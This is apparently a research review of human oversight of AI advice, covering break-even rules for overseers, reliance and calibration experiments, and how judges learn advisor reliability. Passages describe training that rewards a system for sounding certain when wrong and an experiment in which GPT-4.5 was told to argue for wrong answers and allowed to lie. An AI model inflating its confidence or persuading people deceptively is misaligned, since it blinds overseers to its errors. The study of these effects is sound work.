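One objection is that average accuracy is irrelevant because oversight aims to stop serious errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker describe oversight as effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system. Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that human oversight is a core requirement of the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 14 of the Act, the aim of oversight is similarly to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) add in *When Are Combinations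 of Humans and AI Useful?* that in fields such as radiology or bail decisions, including people may be worthwhile even when AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors.

The objection is right about accuracy, but the rule can take costs into account. Let L be the loss when a wrong answer gets through and K the loss when the overseer rejects a right one. Approving everything costs (1 − p)L per answer on average. With an overseer, the average loss is

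(1 − p)(1 − c)L + pfK

which is lower than the loss from approving everything if

c / f > p / (1 − p) × K / L

For example, if missing an error is 19 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the required ratio for a 95% accurate advisor is 1 instead of 19.

The sceptical reviewer of 100 medical answers rejected four of the five errors along with ten right answers. Her ratio is 7.6, well short of 19. But she prevented four losses of size L and caused ten of size K, so her decisions lead to a smaller total loss than approving everything whenever a missed error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If it does 20 times as much, approving everything leads to a loss of 100 units and her decisions to a loss of 30.

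If missed errors are harmful enough, the hospital would do better to reject everything, which amounts to not using the system. Compared with that policy, the reviewer lets through one error and 85 right answers, so she is worth having only if a missed error is less than 85 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. For an overseer like Ben, who rejects right and wrong answers equally often, the lower and upper limits on this ratio are equal, and with a 95% accurate advisor both are 19. If the ratio is lower than that, the hospital should approve everything, and if it is higher, reject everything, so it doesn't need him in either case. High stakes can justify a more suspicious overseer, but only if she can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance in these terms, as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes".

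K depends on what happens after a rejection. It is small if a pharmacist rechecks the answer, and the main loss may then be the reviewer's time, which the formula leaves out. It can be very large if the rejection is final. If the AI system had correctly warned that fluconazole is dangerous with warfarin and the reviewer had overruled it, her rejection would have caused the bleeding that oversight is supposed to prevent. A hospital should therefore measure the two rates separately for answers that call a treatment safe and answers that call it dangerous.

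### An experiment with used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 cars from their photographs, specifications and asking prices, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none did so professionally.

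The model gave three verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both. All participants saw the combined verdict. Some groups also saw the two partial verdicts, a written explanation, or both. Mishra and colleagues expected that a clash between the photographs and the specifications would prompt people to look more closely and catch more errors.

Participants rejected 30.5% of the advice. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. Their catch rate was about 39% and their wrongful rejection rate was about 28%, a ratio of 1.4, when the break-even rule requires 3. Participants were right 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

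| What participants saw | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Ratio | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 44% | 32% | 1.4 | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 36% | 28% | 1.3 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 40% | 28% | 1.4 | 63.9% |
| With partial verdicts and explanations | 35% | 23% | 1.6 | 66.9% |

The richest interface mainly led people to accept more advice, so the last column alone doesn't show that it helped them judge the advice. Their wrongful rejection rate fell from 32% to 23%, but their catch rate also fell, from 44% to 35%. When advice is right three times out of four, accepting more of it raises accuracy even if people choose at random which advice to accept. Sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4 in all four groups. Each group saw only about 240 pieces of wrong advice in total, so differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the experiment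 could have missed a modest real improvement.

Seeing partial verdicts that agreed with each other made participants accept right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and catch fewer errors (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Seeing partial verdicts that disagreed had almost no effect on either rate. The agreement should not have reassured participants, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at 75% whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

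These overseers' overrides would be worthwhile only if a missed error were between 2.1 and about 3.5 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. Above that range, it would be better to reject all the advice. The sceptical reviewer's range is much wider, from 2.5 to 85, because she is far better at telling right advice from wrong.

Professional overseers might do better than these participants, who earned a fixed £2.50 however well they judged and never found out the right answers. All four groups received advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without it.

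### Do people and AI do better together?

Earlier experiments found a similar pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

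The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds, so the break-even ratio was 2.7 for each. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made.

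Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but most of the comparison is between experiments that also differ in other ways. Their averages also can't show whether the human overseers prevented the most serious errors.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments predate today's language models, and there were signs that the gap between human-AI combinations and the better partner alone might be closing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023. The same researchers have since repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard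 deviations, and again fell short of the better partner, this time by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The confidence intervals for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has disappeared. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies of generative AI never measured how well the AI did alone. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

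The best evidence on the other side comes from conversations. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. People talking to GPT-4o did better than either. The conversations turned a wrong answer into a right one on an estimated 29% of questions, and a right answer into a wrong one on an estimated 8.6%. People improved even on questions that the models could not solve alone.

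Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations and could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. One likely reason for the difference is that people in a conversation can ask about a doubtful step and get a new answer, rather than having only the choice to accept or reject the advice. The break-even rule describes fixed advice, so an overseer who can question the system has more options than the rule allows for. However, GPT-4o left much more room for improvement than an advisor that is right 95% of the time.

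### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers call accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice "appropriate reliance", but they don't agree on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can rise simply because people accept more advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but both measures count right and wrong advice alike.

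About ten experiments used a pair of measures that require the judge to answer before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the judge switches to the AI's answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when she starts out right and the AI is wrong. Both measures leave out questions where the judge and the AI agree from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell in those cases whether she relied on the advice.

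Relative self-reliance does not count errors that a reviewer approves because she shares the system's misconceptions. Leaving them out makes sense for studying influence, but in oversight it hides errors that lower her catch rate.

People can catch far fewer AI errors than their rate of keeping right answers suggests. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80% of the time. But these cases made up only 13% of all decisions, while the AI was wrong in 23%. In most of the AI's other errors, people had made the same mistake before seeing its advice. If they stuck with it, they caught only about 45% of the AI's errors overall. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only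 34% of the time.

Even measures with the same name may not be comparable. Raees and Papangelis list one formula for over-reliance that divides the number of times a judge abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one by the number of all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. If a judge switches to the AI's answer half the time when it is wrong, and it is wrong in 20 of 40 disagreements, her over-reliance is 25%. With a better system that is wrong in only 4 of 40, her over-reliance drops to 5%, although she is just as easily misled. The catch rate doesn't have this problem, because it includes only cases where the advice is wrong.

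An overseer may have a low catch rate because she overlooks clues or because there are none to find. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these cases by comparing the overseer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and accepts the AI's advice equally often. It calls the difference between their scores discrimination loss. The warfarin reviewer's discrimination loss might be very small, since even an ideal decision-maker with only her information might have approved the prescription.

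## Reliance on the advisor's confidence

A reviewer who can't check an answer can still notice how sure the advisor sounds. Some advisors give a number, such as 90%, and others write "definitely" or "I think". If the advisor sounds less sure when it is wrong, the reviewer can find errors she couldn't otherwise spot, but an advisor that always sounds equally sure gives her no sign of which answers to doubt.

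### Calibration and resolution

An advisor's confidence is the probability the advisor assigns to an answer being right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the advisor is right, so a calibrated advisor is right on 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence. Resolution is how much higher the advisor's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

Suppose Clara and David each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Clara says she is 80% sure of each answer. David says he is 99% sure of half his answers and 90% sure of the other half.

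| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 answers | 99% on 50 answers, 90% on 50 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 49 of the first 50, 31 of the other 50 |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 14.5 points |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after grouping the answers by stated confidence. The AUC (area under the curve) measures resolution. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no resolution, and 1 is perfect resolution.

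Clara is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use her confidence to tell which 20 answers are wrong. David overstates his confidence, yet 19 of his 20 errors are among the 50 answers he calls 90% certain. A reviewer with time to recheck 50 answers would therefore reach 19 of David's errors but only about ten of Clara's. Rejecting all 50 of David's less confident answers without checking them would still be a mistake, because 31 of them are right.

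### The confidence heuristic

Judges often hear how confident an advisor is without knowing how well calibrated that confidence is. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, proposed that people then use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise.

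*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two advisors who predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of 24. The overconfident advisor's stated confidence was 15 percentage points higher, at 80% where the other said 65%. Two thirds of the students who evaluated them preferred to hire the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University (2001). The advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were and, in the third experiment, how often the students thought they had been right.

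The students' preference is understandable. On each of the 18 stocks that both advisors got right, the overconfident advisor had given the actual outcome a higher probability. Exaggeration made the forecasts worse only on the other six. For a stock with a 65% chance of rising, a forecast of 65% has an average squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 80%. That difference is hard to notice without scoring the forecasts.

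Relying on confidence can also be sensible. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) studied real advisors, who expressed their own confidence, and judges who received no feedback. More confident advisors were more persuasive, but as Sah and colleagues point out, they also tended to be more accurate. The advisors earned more when the judge was right, and both sides knew it, so judges had good reason to take confidence seriously. Price and Stone's design is a better test of the heuristic because the extra confidence reflected no extra knowledge.

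Other studies suggest that advisors don't always need to sound certain. According to Gaertig and Simmons (2023), the evidence is mixed on whether a confidence interval makes people follow an estimate more or less closely. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes research by the same pair in which people judged confident advisors favourably but didn't mind uncertain advice. People can like confident advisors and still accept uncertain advice because a forecaster can say with complete confidence that the chance of rain is 60%.

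In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people inclined to reflect saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. An advisor's confidence must vary to have any resolution, but the variation helps only if the advisor is less confident in its wrong answers.

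### When a confident advisor turns out to be wrong

Confidence can make people less credible once others see them make an error. In the first experiment of Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either sure or unsure, and in half of the versions made an error about when a thief had left a room. Students found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that an unsure witness who had erred was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who had not.

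In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and an unconfident witness. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) explain this by a presumption of calibration. People treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how the two are related for a particular person, and then they use that evidence instead. Judging calibration seems to take more thought than following confidence. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, while children aged five and six used information about confidence and accuracy but not calibration.

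Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident advisor. To find out why the results differ, Sah and colleagues varied confidence and accuracy separately. In their first experiment, 184 people estimated ten strangers' weights from photographs of head and shoulders. Each participant had one fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen the whole body. The advisor was either about 95% or about 30% confident. On the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

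Participants rated the confident advisor who had been wrong least credible, at 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the unconfident advisor who had been wrong and 4.0 for the confident one who had been right. For the last five photographs, participants received advice but no stated confidence or feedback. They gave the advice a weight of 0.84 if the advisor had been right before and 0.54, still more than halfway toward the advice, if the advisor had been wrong five times in a row. The advisor's earlier confidence made no clear difference to these weights.

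The second experiment varied the feedback given to its 377 participants. After each photograph, some learned how far off the advisor had been, some got no feedback, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight on confident advice | Weight on unconfident advice | Effect of the advisor's accuracy on the weight |
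|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Clear: 0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not statistically significant |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None |

When feedback was free, the difference in influence between confident and unconfident advice was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, people moved their estimates almost all the way to confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. They were more cautious when rating the advisor. They rated a confident, accurate advisor 3.5 without feedback and 4.4 after seeing the advisor's results, but gave the advice about the same weight in both cases.

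Participants who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time. Those with a confident advisor needed it more, but only 35% of them ever bought it, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident advisor. A reviewer with limited time could make the same mistake by checking an AI's hesitant answers and missing its confident errors.

Confident advisors therefore lose influence when the judge can easily see their errors, and keep it otherwise. The mismatch between their confidence and their accuracy must also be obvious. An advisor who deserves 95% confidence has about a one in three million chance of being wrong five times in a row, so Sah and colleagues' participants could hardly miss the problem. If the overconfident stock advisor claimed 90% on average, six errors in 24 predictions were much weaker evidence, because an advisor who deserved that confidence would make at least six errors about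 3% of the time. Sah and colleagues add that Price and Stone's students made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention to the results.

### How sure language models are and how sure they sound

A language model's confidence can differ from the confidence its answer conveys. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) calculated three models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The researchers then showed people the models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

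The models' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the default explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. In the standard signal detection model, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.3, compared with roughly 1 for the models' confidence. A sensitivity of 0.3 is within the range for the people who judged GPT-5.1's advice on used cars. Most of the models' information about which answers were wrong never reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

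In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. People were much more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

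The researchers then simulated a model that says "I am not sure" when its confidence is low, by keeping only the judgements where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to find better ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An overseer who can pass a doubtful answer to an expert would still benefit from the clearer wording.

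These figures come from older models, which were right only 50–63% of the time on questions the researchers chose to cover a wide range of confidence. Still, an AUC in the high 0.7s is not unusual. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks for semantic entropy, which estimates a model's uncertainty from how much its repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

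People may not use an advisor's stated confidence even when they see it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates, and the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched answers. The quality of the explanation substantially changed the effect of confidence.

People can learn to correct for an AI system's miscalibration if they find out after each answer whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of moving dots, then an AI system's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right. The two colours had equally many dots, so only the stated confidence could help them. Each participant did this 50 times, and the AI system was right half the time.

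Participants with an overconfident system caught 38% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 81% in the last ten. In those last ten trials, they rejected only 8% of its right answers. Groups with a calibrated or underconfident system improved about as much. A fourth group had a system that was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. This group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

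Li and Steyvers model what participants learned with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the system's stated confidence and v is the probability that the participant thinks it is right. The number b represents general trust, and w represents how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. After each trial, the participant adjusts both in proportion to the difference between v and what happened. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. With these values, a stated confidence of 60% would at first have led a participant to expect a right answer 70% of the time, and by the end only 32% of the time.

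The participants had unusually informative confidence scores to learn from, because the researchers generated scores that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99). Feedback can teach an overseer that David is right about 62% of the time when he reports 90% confidence, but it can't make Clara's confidence useful, because she reports the same number for right and wrong answers.

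### Models that decline to answer

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, which is called abstention. How much abstention helps depends on resolution. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. If David declined the 50 questions he was less sure of, his error rate would fall from 20% to 2%, but he would withhold 31 of his 80 right answers. Clara couldn't reduce her error rate by abstaining, because she is equally confident in all her answers.

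Abstention may also change how people treat the answers a model does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, ran a judge-advisor experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI system. For roughly half of them, the system withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. These participants had read that the system would give recommendations when its input was likely to help, but the researchers picked the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and nobody learned which choices were right.

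Among the 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, those whose system sometimes abstained accepted 53% of the advice on the last two decisions, compared with 38% for those whose system always answered. The other participants accepted 68% with abstention and 73% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention spared the self-rated experts some of the effort of reconciling advice with their own judgement. The comparison group may also have grown tired of the advice because, in place of the two abstentions, their system recommended an alternative that was sometimes no better than what they had already chosen. Either way, abstention made the experts more willing to accept advice but gave them no information about its quality. That did no harm here because the advice was never wrong. With a system that makes mistakes,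 the same willingness could reduce their catch rate, especially if they assume it gives advice only when that advice is correct.

### The effect of advice on the judge's certainty

Advice can also make a judge more confident in her answer without making the answer better. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, studied how advice changed both people's best estimates and the range of values they considered possible. When a good advisor largely agreed with someone's first opinion, the estimate and its accuracy barely changed, but the person's confidence rose significantly. A weight of advice calculated from estimates alone does not measure this influence. Since people already tend to be overconfident, agreement can make their overconfidence worse.

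Some increase in confidence is justified, because two people are less likely to both be wrong than one person is. The size of the increase depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer is right on 60% of two-option questions and an AI system on 80%. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 86% of the time. If the system errs only on questions that the reviewer also gets wrong, an answer they agree on is right 75% of the time, and a reviewer who treats the agreement as independent confirmation would be 11 percentage points too confident. Shared mistakes were common in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Agreement can also make the reviewer trust the system more on later questions, particularly if she was already sure of her own answer.

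Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%, without making them more confident. Seeing the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In an exploratory analysis, each extra point of confidence before seeing the advice was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

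The advisor's certainty seems to affect how confident the judge is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. They were also more confident when its advice was right, but that effect was much smaller. An overseer's confidence in a decision may therefore reflect the system's certainty more than the quality of its answer.

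Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that judges who saw other people's opinions before forming their own were more accurate but less confident than judges who already had an opinion. If the same holds for people overseeing AI, their stated confidence would be a poor measure of how well they have checked an answer.

### Training that rewards sounding certain

An AI system's confidence helps an overseer catch errors only if it is lower when the system is wrong. Training on human approval could weaken this connection. Sah and colleagues found that participants without feedback gave confident advice far more weight, whether or not it was right, and raters who can't verify answers are in much the same position. If raters approve confident answers more often, training will make the system sound confident more often, including when it is wrong. Training could also make explanations longer, since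 length had a similar effect on Steyvers and colleagues' participants.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Only a few weight-of-advice studies recorded the advisor's confidence, so the overall average of 0.39 can't show how much confidence matters. Sah and colleagues compared confidence levels of 95% and 30%, and a real system's confidence may vary much less from answer to answer.

Even a small change in how an advisor expresses confidence can matter, though. Suppose David notices that people accept more of his advice when he says he is 99% sure, so he starts saying it about every answer. This raises his stated confidence by only nine percentage points on half of his answers, and he still gets 80 out of 100 right. But his stated confidence no longer shows which answers are more likely to be wrong, so a reviewer who rechecks 50 answers can expect to reach only ten of his 20 errors instead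 of 19.

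## Learning how reliable an advisor is, with and without feedback

If an advisor sounds equally sure of right and wrong answers, a judge can still learn from experience how often the advisor is right. The simplest way is through ground-truth feedback, or seeing the correct answer after making a decision. Overseers often don't get this feedback, so it matters how much people can learn without it.

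*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) studied how advisors acquire reputations. Three studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People formed opinions of advisors quickly but revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks a new advisor is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 60% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each wrong answer divides them by 4, because poor advisors make four times as many mistakes. It therefore takes more than three right answers to offset one wrong answer. If the good advisor is right 99% of the time and the poor one 95%, it takes about 39 right answers. Errors are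 more informative than successes whenever the poor advisor is right at least half the time.

An advisor's reputation can also recover after a bad forecast. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people manage a city's flood defences for ten rounds. In each round, participants predicted a river's water level, saw a forecast, revised their prediction and then learned the actual level. Half believed the forecasts came from an algorithm and half believed they came from a human expert, although the forecasts were identical. Participants who followed the first forecast lost 30% of their tokens, but all the later forecasts were good. The bad forecast did not hurt the algorithm's reputation more than the expert's, contrary to what algorithm aversion would predict, and people's use of the algorithm's advice then rose more than their use of the expert's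 over the remaining rounds.

### Learning without seeing the answers

Yaniv and Kleinberger's judges could also tell better advisors from worse ones without seeing the right answers. They estimated the years of historical events and saw each advisor's best guess with a low and a high estimate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how they might have done it. For the signing of the US Constitution in 1787, a range from 1100 to 2020 suggests that the advisor has no idea. Most people can dismiss a best guess of 1450 because it is so far off. A guess of 1778 is close enough to jog the judge's memory, which gives her a reason to think the advisor knows some history.

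*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes a more general explanation, the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, which also works for questions with only two options. If a judge is 95% sure of her answer and the advisor agrees, then as far as she can tell, the advisor has a 95% chance of being right. If the advisor disagrees, that chance is 5%. When she is only 55% sure, agreement means a 55% chance and disagreement a 45% chance, so neither tells her much about the advisor. By keeping a running average of these chances, she can form an opinion of the advisor without ever seeing the correct answers.

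The method works because accurate people tend to agree with each other. On a two-option question, judge and advisor agree if both are right or both are wrong. If the judge is right with probability a, the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent,

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The table compares how often a judge would agree with two advisors, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

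| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with the 80% advisor | Agreement with the 60% advisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A judge who is guessing agrees with every advisor half the time, so she learns nothing about any of them. Even a fairly good judge needs many questions to tell advisors apart. In one experiment in *Psychology of advisor choice*, participants were right about 71% of the time and answered 30 questions with each of two advisors, who were right 80% and 60% of the time. At those rates, the worse advisor has roughly a 30% chance of agreeing with a participant at least as often as the better one. A judge can learn faster by relying mainly on the questions she is sure about, where the advisors' rates of agreement with her differ most.

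Pescetelli and Yeung first tested their account with 46 people who judged which of two boxes contained more dots after seeing them for about a sixth of a second. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, one of four fictional advisors gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each level of accuracy, one advisor was well calibrated and always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants heard from each advisor about 100 times. Half the participants also heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

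Participants who never heard the tone were still influenced more by the accurate advisors than by the inaccurate ones, and more by the calibrated advisors than by the uncalibrated ones. Their ratings of the advisors' competence showed the same pattern, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, though with only 23 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

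### When judge and advisor make the same mistakes

Agreement is a misleading sign of an advisor's reliability when the judge and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Two advisors, Emma and Frank, then give her their answers.

| | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the judge's 70 right answers | 55 times | 55 times |
| Agrees with the judge's 30 wrong answers | 5 times | 25 times |
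| Total agreement | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Emma and Frank differ only on the 30 questions that the judge gets wrong. Emma has the right answer to 25 of them, while Frank repeats the judge's mistake on 25. Emma is a much better advisor, but a judge who rates advisors by how often they agree with the judge's own answers will prefer Frank.

Taking confidence into account helps, but not enough to put Emma ahead of Frank. Suppose the judge was 90% sure of 50 answers and got 45 of them right, then guessed on the other 50 and got 25 right. If she counts only the answers she was sure of, and the advisors agree with right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, Emma agrees with about 36 of the 50 and Frank with about 40. Frank agrees more often because he also shares some of the mistakes she was sure about.

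Pescetelli and Yeung gave two of the four advisors in their second experiment these same rates of agreement. Of the other two, one was accurate and agreed often, and one was inaccurate and agreed less often. The 23 participants who got no feedback rated the advisors who agreed more often as more competent, and their ratings showed no sign that they could tell which advisors were accurate. Accurate advisors influenced their answers slightly more, as the confidence account predicts, but agreement had a larger effect. Another 23 people got feedback on every answer. Their ratings depended mostly on accuracy, but they still favoured advisors who agreed with them.

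In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, all the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. One agreed with 80% of a participant's right answers when the participant was confident and 60% when the participant was unsure. Another did the reverse, and another agreed with 70% regardless. Without feedback, people trusted the advisor who backed their confident answers more than the one who agreed at a constant rate. They also seemed to prefer that advisor to the one who backed their unsure answers, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that people use their own confidence to judge advisors is modest. With feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the advisor who backed their unsure answers. This makes sense, because confirmation is more useful to someone in doubt.

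An overseer who shares an AI system's misconceptions is in the same position as Frank's judge. If she knows much less than the system but doesn't share its mistakes, agreement won't systematically mislead her, though she will learn almost nothing from it.

### Conversations with helpful and unhelpful AI advisors

The advisors in the dots task could give only an answer and a confidence level, but Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with an advisor that could argue. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (a pure guess) to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It goes down, but most people think it goes up. Participants got only about half of the 30 questions right.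 They then discussed five of their answers with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, which established its track record, a helpful model argued for the right answer every time, a mixed model half the time and an unhelpful model never. Students saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, about a question the student had been unsure of, the model always argued against the student's first answer, whether or not that answer was right.

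In the second experiment, 128 students did the same without seeing the right answers. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (always right) | 95% | 90% |
| Mixed (right half the time) | 80% | 88% |
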